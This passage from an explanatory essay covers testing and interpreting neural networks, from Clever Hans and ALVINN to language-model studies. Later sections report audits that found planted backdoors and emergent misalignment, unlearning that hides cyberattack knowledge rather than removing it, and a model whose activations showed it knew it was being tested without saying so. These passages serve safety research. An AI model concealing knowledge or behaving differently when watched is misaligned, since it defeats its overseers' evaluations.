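Next, the tester splits the message in half, checks which half still goes to junk, and repeats the process on that half. If a single word in a 64-word message is responsible, six halvings will find it. Halving fails when two parts cause the failure together and are in different halves, because neither half then goes to junk. The tester then has to remove smaller pieces one at a time, and might find that the greeting, the day and the signature don't matter, which leaves only the word "free" and the link.

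At least four rules fit this result. The tester writes them down, along with what each predicts for messages that differ from the stripped-down one in a single respect:

| Message contains | "Free" is enough | A link is enough | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free" and a link | junk | junk | junk | junk |
| "free" only | junk | inbox | inbox | junk |
| a link only | inbox | junk | inbox | junk |

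The first row is the failure itself, which can't distinguish the rules. We can tell them apart using the other two rows, because each rule predicts a different pair of results there. Writing down the predictions before running the filter helps, because people can usually fit a result to the explanation they already prefer.

If the results suggest that the word "free" triggers the filter, the tester checks predictions that could easily turn out wrong. The filter should then junk "Feel free to call me" but not a message offering a "complimentary" slot. If these predictions hold, the developers might add harmless messages containing "free" to the training data and train the filter again. They then need to test it on messages not used in the diagnosis or the repair, because it may have learned only the examples they added. They also need to repeat the old tests, in case the repair lets real junk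 through.

### What Clever Hans was reading

In 1904 a horse in Berlin called Hans seemed able to read, do sums, name the day of the week for a given date and recognise musical notes. He gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him, and a commission that examined the horse that September found no tricks. In *Clever Hans*, published in 1907, Oskar Pfungst described the experiments that explained how Hans answered.

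Pfungst first tested whether Hans worked out the answers himself or depended on a questioner who knew them. If Hans could think, it shouldn't matter whether the questioner knew the answer. In one test, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans had heard both, and then asked for the sum. They alternated these trials with ones where the questioner knew the answer, so that tiredness couldn't explain the failures.

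| Task | Right when the questioner knew | Right when the questioner didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

The horse Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right although the questioner didn't know the answers. But Hans's keeper was standing there and had worked out those four answers. When the questions moved to more distant dates, which the keeper couldn't work out as easily, Hans failed. Pfungst concluded that nobody present at such a test should know the answer.

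The horse was therefore getting something from people, but it could have been a sound, a sight or a smell. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear a question that someone only thought. When he blocked the sound that he supposed his inner speech made, 19 of 20 answers were wrong, and when he let it through, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated both kinds of trial and found that Hans sometimes answered correctly when the sound was supposedly blocked. Hans did equally well when Pfungst didn't ask the question at all, even silently. Von Osten's expectations had probably produced his results, since he was the questioner in every trial.

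Pfungst tested whether the horse, Hans, relied on seeing the questioner by fitting him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 6% of the 35 trials in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort can't explain the difference. In another 11 trials, it was unclear whether he could see the questioner, because he kept straining to get a look.

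This experiment could easily have gone wrong. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials it was doubtful whether Hans could see. He got 72% of those right, compared with 24% of the 25 in which he couldn't see. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones in which Hans's view was blocked. On that count, Hans answered 53% correctly without seeing anyone, which would have seemed to rule out a visual signal.

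Pfungst noticed the signal while watching von Osten. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, they raised their heads a little without knowing it, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. In 29 of 30 trials, lowering his head started the tapping, with or without a question. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20. This is stronger evidence than the blinders alone, because Pfungst could produce any answer he wanted, including wrong ones.

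Hans, like a network that has learned a shortcut, had learned a rule that worked on familiar inputs. It worked because his questioners had almost always known the answer.

### ALVINN at the bridge

In 1991 a self-driving Humvee swerved as it approached a bridge. Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, grabbed the wheel in time to avoid a crash. The vehicle was steered by ALVINN, a small neural network trained on a few minutes of a person's driving. According to the 2016 Scientific American article *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, Pomerleau found the cause only after extensively testing the network's responses to different images. The network had been using the grass beside the road to judge the road's direction, and the bridge had no grass.

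Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, gives a more technical account of this kind of failure. He trained each network on a stretch of road less than two miles long. On one stretch, the grass that was always to the left appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the camera image. The triangle was larger the further left the vehicle was, so its size reliably showed how sharply to turn right. On a bridge, a concrete barrier replaced the grass.

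He measured the effect with 180 test images, 32 of which showed a guardrail that was absent from most of the training images. The average steering error on those 32 was more than twice the average on the whole set. He also printed the weights of each of the network's four hidden neurons (those between its input and output) as a picture, which was possible because each neuron had one weight per pixel. The largest weights were in the upper corners, while the middle and bottom of the image had little influence on the network's output. These weights were useful to read because each corresponded to a visible place in the image, which isn't true of weights deeper inside a larger network.

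His first repair, adding random noise to the training inputs, made the steering worse. This was a common way to stop a network from relying on accidental details, and it had reduced errors from 17% to 0.5% in another group's experiment. Here, the noise hid the thin lane markings but left the large patch of grass visible, so the network depended on the grass even more.

Pomerleau then designed noise that resembled the actual problem. Three out of every four times his program showed the network a training image, it first added or removed one patch of fairly even brightness, usually near an upper corner. The network could no longer rely on what appeared there. After this training, its error on the guardrail images was about the same as on the whole test set.

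The repair was convincing because it followed from the diagnosis and worked where the standard remedy had failed. However, the re-test could have been stricter. The guardrail images were new to the network, but they were the same ones that had revealed the fault, so a different bridge would have been a better test.

### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Pfungst could see the signal he was looking for, and Pomerleau could print his network's weights on a page. Researchers studying a language model often have to compare rules that make similar predictions, none of which they can observe directly. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, a study from June 2026, shows one way to compare them. It tested seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, on picking the larger of two lengths or masses.

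If the two numbers are *r*₁ and *r*₂ and the sizes of their units are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the correct answer depends on this margin:

margin = log(*r*₁/*r*₂) + log(*s*₁/*s*₂)

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number part is log(110/1.2), or about 1.96, and the unit part is log(0.01/1), or −2. Adding them gives a margin of about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. Qwen3-4B-Base, the model the team tested most thoroughly, was always right when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but was right only 75% to 79% of the time when they differed by a factor of less than about 1.6.

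Several rules could produce this pattern. A model might convert both quantities to a common unit and then compare them imprecisely. It might also notice separately that 110 is larger than 1.2 and that a metre is larger than a centimetre, and weigh these two cues against each other. The team measured how strongly the model preferred each answer and calculated how well each rule predicted that preference. These are the *R*² values for metric lengths, where 1 would be a perfect prediction:

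| Rule | All pairs | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| The correct margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The exact number part and unit part | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The rules mostly favour the same answer, so they are fairly hard to tell apart over all pairs, but the near-ties separate them. The correct rule's 0.022 makes it look worse than it is, because the margin hardly varies among near-ties and so can't explain much. The crude rule's 0.763 is more informative, because the rule predicts most of the variation in the model's preference even though it ignores how much larger one number is than the other. It gives "110 cm or 1.2 m" the same score as "130 cm or 1.2 m", although the correct answers differ.

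The researchers also checked simpler explanations. Swapping the order of the two quantities left the model's choice unchanged in 93.9% of cases, so position had little influence. Rules based on the first digits or the number of digits reached at most 0.186 on near-ties. When they related each rule to the preference with a curve instead of a straight line, the correct margin was the best predictor over all pairs but still did poorly on near-ties.

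The rule could predict well even if the model didn't use it, so the team also changed activations inside the model. They trained a program to find which combinations of activations carry the number part and which carry the unit part. Suppose they take the number part from "500 cm or 5 m", which is 2, and the unit part from "7 m or 7 km", which is −3, and insert both while the model is answering a third question. The total is then −1, so if the model uses the rule, it should choose the second quantity, whatever the third question was.

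The model's answer changed or stayed the same as predicted 89.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 80.8% when the team instead assumed that the model stores the two quantities on a common scale, and 80.5% and 77.7% under two other assumptions. When the team swapped the sources for the two parts, the figure fell to about chance, as it should if the combinations of activations carry different information.

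These interventions are good evidence that the model handles numbers and units separately. They don't show that it combines them crudely, because a model could also calculate each part exactly, add the two, and always be right. The evidence for a crude rule comes from the predictions in the table. The researchers caution that their methods don't uniquely identify the model's algorithm and can't rule out exact calculation. They say their result resembles the heuristics other researchers found in language models' addition.

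The study covers only answers that a model gives immediately. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a related model that reasons in writing first, often converted the units explicitly. Given 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second. Its written steps may not match its internal ones, but a user who allows such reasoning could get answers from a different procedure than the one studied.

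### Performance and competence

Hans gave correct answers without the ability they seemed to require. A system can also have an ability that the test keeps it from showing. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system is capable of, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. For example, people who know how to multiply still make mistakes when they have to remember too many digits at once.

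In 2020 the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. An image network may change its answer because of an alteration too faint for people to see. A person who still answers correctly hasn't necessarily understood the picture better, because they couldn't see the alteration. Firestone recommended giving people and machines similar limits, or adapting the task to each, before drawing conclusions about what either can do.

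The distinction can also be used to excuse any failure, by claiming that the ability was there but hidden. To avoid this, the tester should name the suspected obstacle, predict what will happen without it, and remove it while changing as little else as possible. A dispute in 2025 shows how difficult the last step can be.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They used four puzzles that could be made gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks has 2*ᴺ* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

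The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on puzzles up to a certain size, but on larger ones their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that point they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method didn't help on the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked problem-solving abilities that carry over to harder problems.

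Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, raised two main objections. The first was that some answers were too long for the models to write. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks takes some 330,000 tokens, while the models could write at most 64,000 to 100,000. One model had stopped partway through a list "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, nearly all the answers were right and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledged that there were too few trials for reliable statistics.

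The second objection was more damaging. Apple's team had included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution and counted the models' answers to them as failures. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

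Shojaee and colleagues revised their work in response. They dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also gave the models the method for a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, and again it didn't help.

On the Tower of Hanoi, their reply to the first objection is convincing. Most models failed at eight or nine disks, though the eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit. Lawsen noticed this too and suggested that the models had decided to stop early. Stopping early would leave the list of moves incomplete, but it wouldn't explain why the models typically made a wrong move after about 40 moves with eight disks.

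Small, random slips could still explain part of the collapse, since one wrong move spoils the whole answer. A model that gets 2% of moves wrong will make its first mistake after about 50 moves on average, and will almost never complete 255. But it would also fail nearly half of the 31-move puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost all of those. Its individual moves must therefore have become less reliable as the number of disks grew.

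The test with programs removed the limit on length but also changed the task. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model may have memorized the program. Shojaee and colleagues gave a similar reason for barring the models from using programming tools, and compared the ban to asking students to do integration by hand. Asking for the program would still be sensible for someone who only wanted the puzzle solved.

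In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) made a smaller change. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. The model still struggled at about eight disks, which is further evidence that the output limit was not the main cause. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. They often moved back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

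By contrast, when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested River Crossing using only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It also easily solved the puzzles with a boat for two, including the three-pair kind on which Apple's models had failed. It did worst on four and five pairs with a boat for three, perhaps because those puzzles have so few solutions. The number of moves was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had argued.

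The original study found a real weakness in how the models handled the Tower of Hanoi, but its title claims much more than the experiments support. The models often described the method correctly but failed to carry it out, which is a narrower fault than an inability to reason.

Later experiments have tried to locate that fault. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used puzzles with at most eight disks so that output limits couldn't explain the failures. In *LEAD* (2026), the model receives the best strategy and must write down the position after every move. Researchers can then distinguish a badly chosen move from a good move whose result the model recorded wrongly. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the tests to nine kinds of puzzle and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro. It attributes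 a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to local errors that compound as each extra disk doubles the number of moves. All of these models are older than today's best, so the results don't establish eight disks as a limit for current models.

### Causes that nobody suspects

All these diagnoses depended on somebody thinking of the right explanation. Software that explains a network's answers may not remove this need. Some tools highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer. Others measure the influence of a concept the user specifies, or list the training examples that mattered most.

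In 2022 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested all three kinds of tool in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in sets of images, so that a feature such as a blurred background appeared with a particular answer, then trained networks on the images and verified that they relied on the shortcuts. The tools were ineffective at revealing a shortcut to a user who didn't already know about it, especially when the feature was hard to see, like the blur. The highlighting tools also sometimes pointed to a planted feature in networks that didn't depend on it.

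If a network relies on a blurred background, a tool may highlight the background, but the user still has to guess whether the blur, the colour or the objects in it affected the answer. A tool that measures the influence of a concept can't help until someone suggests the concept. Once a user suspects blur, they can test it more directly by comparing the network's answers on two copies of an image that differ only in whether the background is blurred.

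Those tools are now old, and AI agents can try far more explanations than a person could. But the difficulty remained in Anthropic's 2025 trials of auditing agents, where a single investigation without a hint usually missed the planted fault. Pooling many investigations helped, so it may help to start from many different guesses.

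## Can a network's internals predict what it does on new inputs?

A tester who sees only inputs and outputs can miss a fault that none of the test inputs triggers. Someone with the weights can also look inside the network as it processes familiar inputs and try to predict what it will do on new ones. This tests understanding more strictly than describing the network's parts, because a prediction can turn out to be wrong.

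### Forecasting a rule from attention

Li and colleagues made such forecasts for their 270 bracket networks. The networks nearly always answered correctly on familiar strings, but they followed different rules on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. The team looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much information one position takes from each earlier position. A bracket network gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the team recorded how each head divided its attention among the brackets at that marker.

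A position breaks the nesting rule if the string up to that point has more closing brackets than opening ones. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if its attention separated the positions that break the rule from those that don't. Every position of one kind had to receive at least a threshold share of the attention, and every position of the other kind had to receive less, on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds.

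Nearly all of these heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head favours the positions that break the rule. A sign-matching head does the same if the last position breaks the rule, but otherwise favours the positions that don't:

| String | Opening minus closing brackets so far | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| `)())` (familiar) | −1, 0, −1, −2 | 1st, 3rd, 4th | 1st, 3rd, 4th |
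| `)(((` (familiar) | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1st | 2nd, 3rd, 4th |
| `())(` (novel) | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 3rd | 1st, 2nd, 4th |

The forecast was that a network would follow the nesting rule on novel strings if at least one of its heads was hierarchical on familiar ones. None of the one-layer networks had such a head, and none learned nesting. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head gave the nesting rule's answer, "no", to most of the novel strings. About a third of the networks that behaved this way had no such head, so the forecast missed them.

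The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because two-layer networks tend towards nesting anyway. So Li and colleagues also measured how often a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect forecast 1. They fitted the forecasts on 150 networks and tested them on the other 120. In a harder test, they left all 30 networks with a particular combination of depth and weight decay out of the fitting, then tested the forecasts on those.

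| Forecast based on | New networks, known settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the developers had already seen networks with the same settings, the settings alone gave the best forecast, so they didn't need to look inside the networks. With new settings, that forecast was hardly better than guessing, while the two forecasts based on attention still worked fairly well.

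The networks that turn statements into questions gave similar results. The researchers looked for a head that puts more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary verb, which a correct question moves to the front. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head. Of those 59, 76% mostly moved the right verb in new sentences, and 85% of all the networks that did so had the head. All 79 networks had the same settings, so differences in depth or weight decay can't explain the result.

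The method depended on the researchers knowing which two rules to look for and having many networks whose behaviour on novel inputs they could check. The five statistics can be used without knowing the nesting rule, but fitting a forecast to them still requires dozens of networks with known behaviour, which someone testing a single large language model doesn't have.

### Heads that worked against the rule

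A natural explanation for the forecast is that the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, which removes the pattern but leaves the rest of the network unchanged. If the heads carry out the rule, the networks should then follow it less often.

Networks followed the rule less often when their heads detected violations on novel strings, and more often when their heads were sign-matching on those strings. Sign-matching heads were about as good a sign that a network had learned nesting, even though they worked against it. Every novel string ends with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head always favours the positions where nothing is wrong. That may push the network towards answering "yes", although the study didn't trace this step.

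The reversal is clear only when the heads are sorted by their behaviour on novel strings. When Li and colleagues sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, as in the forecast, removing the patterns tended to weaken nesting for both types. The results differ partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on novel ones. A head's behaviour can therefore change with the input, so a description based on familiar strings may be wrong for the novel strings a tester needs it for.

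Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or parts that malfunction on novel strings. The heads were more common in networks trained with weight decay, so, unlike the first-symbol rule, they probably aren't left over from early training. In the question networks, removing the attention patterns of the heads that predicted the rule changed results on new sentences by less than a percentage point on average, so those heads didn't noticeably help or hinder the rule.

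The experiment also shows that the usual way of testing which parts of a network matter can mislead. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had a large effect on novel ones. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A researcher who tested only familiar strings might conclude that the attention patterns were unimportant. Li and colleagues suspect that networks contain backup circuits that make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on novel ones.

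### Predicting errors from causes

Causal evidence has worked better in other studies. Li and colleagues cite *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which tried to predict when a language model would give a wrong answer. It compared causal internal features, which affect the model's answer when a researcher changes them, with features that merely accompany right or wrong answers. Both kinds were identified on familiar inputs, and the causal features better predicted errors on new kinds of input.

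The spam filter shows why this might happen. Suppose one activation responds to offers of money and causes the filter to block the message. Another responds to exclamation marks, which are common in spam but don't affect the filter's decision. Both activations predict the filter's decisions on familiar kinds of mail, but if spammers stop using exclamation marks, only the first will still predict them.

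This is consistent with the bracket results because the two studies predicted different things. Huang, Tao and colleagues predicted which inputs a model would get wrong, while Li and colleagues predicted which networks had learned a certain rule. A side effect of learning the rule is enough to identify those networks. Predicting errors also requires checking the right steps. When Llama-3.1-8B got month questions wrong, its activations often contained the correct sum, so a tester who checked only for the sum would have expected many of those answers to be right.

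Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) went further in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, using an account of a model's internals to design an input that causes the model to make a mistake. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains and determine whether the next word will fit. If lines are 40 characters wide and the current one has 35, adding a space and "telescope" would bring it to 45, so the model should start a new line.

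The researchers found that some attention heads help with the counting by attending to the previous line break. They then inserted "@@", which marks off sections in some computer files, into ordinary text. Some of the heads attended to "@@" as well, which disrupted the count, and the model became worse at predicting the line break. A tester who knew only the model's inputs and outputs would have had little reason to try this. The result supports the account of the counting, but it concerns one narrow skill of an older model.

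### Correct chess moves that later layers override

A correct account of a learned algorithm can still lead to a wrong prediction if other parts of the network determine the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that uses a neural network. Jenner and colleagues had shown in 2024 that one of Leela's networks looks ahead. While it chooses a move in a puzzle, its activations represent later moves in the winning line, and interfering with those activations affects its choice.

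To see which move the 15-layer network favoured partway through, Sandmann and colleagues switched off the later layers' contributions and passed the activations to the part that picks a move. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the complete network chose another. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only puzzles in which the complete network, given the correct earlier moves, assigned each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50%.

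In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, which gives up material for a larger gain. The network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3% of them. Almost half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those take only two moves.

Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the 2024 tests on the forgotten puzzles and found that the look-ahead still worked. In one test, they cut a single connection in an attention head, which carries information from the square where the third move of the winning line lands to the square where the first move lands. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, this reduced the network's preference for the correct move more than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. They could also read the third move from the activations with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved.

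So something after the look-ahead had to be responsible. The researchers suspected a general preference for safe play and measured it with formulas from an older chess program, Stockfish 8, that score features of a position such as the safety of the king. For each layer they calculated:

preference = Σ P(move) · (change in the feature's score after the move)

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the king's safety score by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 20. If a layer gives these moves probabilities of 70% and 30%, its preference is the weighted average of the two changes, −28 + 6 = −22. If the last layer changes the probabilities to 20% and 80%, the preference becomes −8 + 16 = 8. Over thousands of positions, the later layers shifted towards safer moves in this way.

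To test whether the shift caused the failures, the team steered the network, which means adding a fixed set of changes to its activations. They used ordinary positions to find the changes that would make the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, then applied the opposite changes at the second-to-last layer. With this steering, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, its solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the best steering strength, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Changes of the same size in random directions helped much less.

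This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the 71.7% probably overstates how many solutions caution had overridden. Steering also solved 34.4% of a separate set of puzzles that no layer had solved before. Judging from the published figures, these made up more than 200 of the 519 gains. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a less cautious network is evidently better at them in general, and this may explain some of the recovered solutions. Sandmann and colleagues haven't worked out how the network implements its caution, and they ran the causal tests on only one network.

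They did rule out the explanation that the network was playing as it was trained to. Leela's network learns to match the results of a search through possible continuations. When the team ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its effort on the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play the solution. The network's caution presumably helps in ordinary games but carries over to positions where it doesn't.

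The later layers do improve the network's play. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the version without the last layer had a rating of 1,670 and the complete one 2,268. That difference implies an expected score of about 3% for the shorter version against the complete one. A tester therefore can't get better forecasts just by trusting an earlier layer. The full program also finds the forgotten solutions if it searches for long enough, although the last layer makes this take longer.

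A researcher who knew only about the look-ahead would have predicted that the network would play these checkmates, while its failures alone might have led a tester to conclude that it couldn't detect them. Sandmann and colleagues cite a similar 2024 result for language models. Halawi and colleagues gave the models prompts containing false examples and could read correct answers from the middle layers, but the later layers replaced those answers.

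### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Auditors sometimes only need to know whether further training, called fine-tuning, has given a model a behaviour that their tests haven't triggered, rather than what the model will do on every input. This kind of work has become more important at Anthropic, whose interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding networks and now gives priority to present safety problems (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading what a model writes may reveal less than it used to.

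The second part of Shone and Dunlap's neuron study compares the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of its base model. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron keeps its place and an auditor can compare it directly with its earlier version. This isn't possible between separately trained networks, whose neurons are in different orders. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons already had, so if a neuron that responded to a certain topic has changed a lot, its old description is a clue to what the new training affected. This works best if neurons are as readable as they argued in the first part.

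They tried the method on models with three kinds of planted fault:

- A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a certain trigger.
- Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that develops after training on a narrow set of bad examples.
- In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output, although the output seems to have nothing to do with that trait.

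The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. It is especially useful for backdoors, because the changed weights are there whether or not anyone has guessed the trigger. But the auditor needs the base model, which outsiders can get only if the developer has published it. Researchers also planted these faults deliberately, so they may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

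Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons with other tools, though on different tasks. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as methods that require training. Using neurons requires neither labels nor extra training, so they may be a good choice when an auditor doesn't yet have examples of the fault.

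The same study used neurons to examine "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge, in a way that resembled a backdoor, rather than remove it. A model that scores low on questions about cyberattacks may therefore still have the knowledge, and an input that gets around the hiding mechanism could bring it back.

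Other tools translate a model's activations into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the activation's information. In one test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

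Anthropic also used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its answer didn't mention this. However, the training of the two copies doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and fluent descriptions are easy to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

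### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the activity seemed to depend on the emotion. The researchers had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for the number that would look significant by chance. At the usual threshold of 5%, a thousand comparisons on pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

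*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Other teams have obtained plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything, using many of the standard tools, including maps of the important parts of an image, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits. So a convincing explanation of a trained network is weak evidence if the same method would have produced one for an untrained network.

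The study demonstrates this with a copy of BERT that has random weights. It ran the network on 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activity that correlated with positive or negative reviews. Like the salmon study, it did not correct for the number of comparisons, this time on purpose, and some comparisons seemed significant. It also trained a probe, a small classifier meant to read information from a network's activations, and the probe predicted the tone of a review better than chance.

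A statistical correction would remove the chance findings but not the probe's success, because even a random network turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different numbers. The probe can learn which numbers go with which kind of review. The information comes from the words, and the probe interprets it. A probe can therefore show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it.

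The most direct control is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. Suppose a probe reads the tone of reviews from a trained network with 85% accuracy. Compared with guessing, which gets 50%, that is a gain of 35 percentage points. If the probe also gets 70% on random copies, only 15 of those points can come from what the network learned. The comparison also gives a significance test:

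*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, *p* is 1/21, or just under 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that this test eliminated some false discoveries made with probes and greatly reduced many of the remaining effects.

Other controls test narrower questions. Researchers can shuffle the labels to check whether the method finds patterns where there are none, or randomise one part of a network to see whether the finding depends on it. Several of these checks need no retraining and take little compute, even for large models. In the chess study, Sandmann and colleagues used a probe on an untrained network and 50 random steering directions as controls. Li and colleagues guarded against the problem by testing their forecasts on networks they hadn't used for fitting.

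Random copies can't always show which explanation is right, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. This is common when a network has more than one pathway that can produce the answer by itself. Ablating any one of them then changes little, so it may seem that none of them matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit and looking for interventions that would distinguish them. New inputs can also help if the explanations predict different answers to them.

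## How much does passing the tests prove?

Around 1970 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Passing every test is still some evidence that a network rarely fails, because one that failed often would probably have failed at least one test. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a network passes them all.

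### The rule of three

Suppose a network fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and a tester draws *n* inputs at random. Each input has a probability of 1 − *p* of causing no failure, so the probability that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, we reject any value of *p* for which a clean result had less than a 5% chance. The largest value we can't reject satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

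Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* · log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. A rate that high would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be zero, but these tests aren't enough to distinguish the two cases. To have the same confidence that the network fails no more than once in a billion uses, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

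The calculation assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If a judge model catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. It also assumes that the tests are independent. A tester who writes 100 templates and fills in each one 100 ways has 10,000 test inputs, but if versions of the same template tend to pass or fail together, they provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests. The limit is then about 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses.

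### When real use differs from the tests

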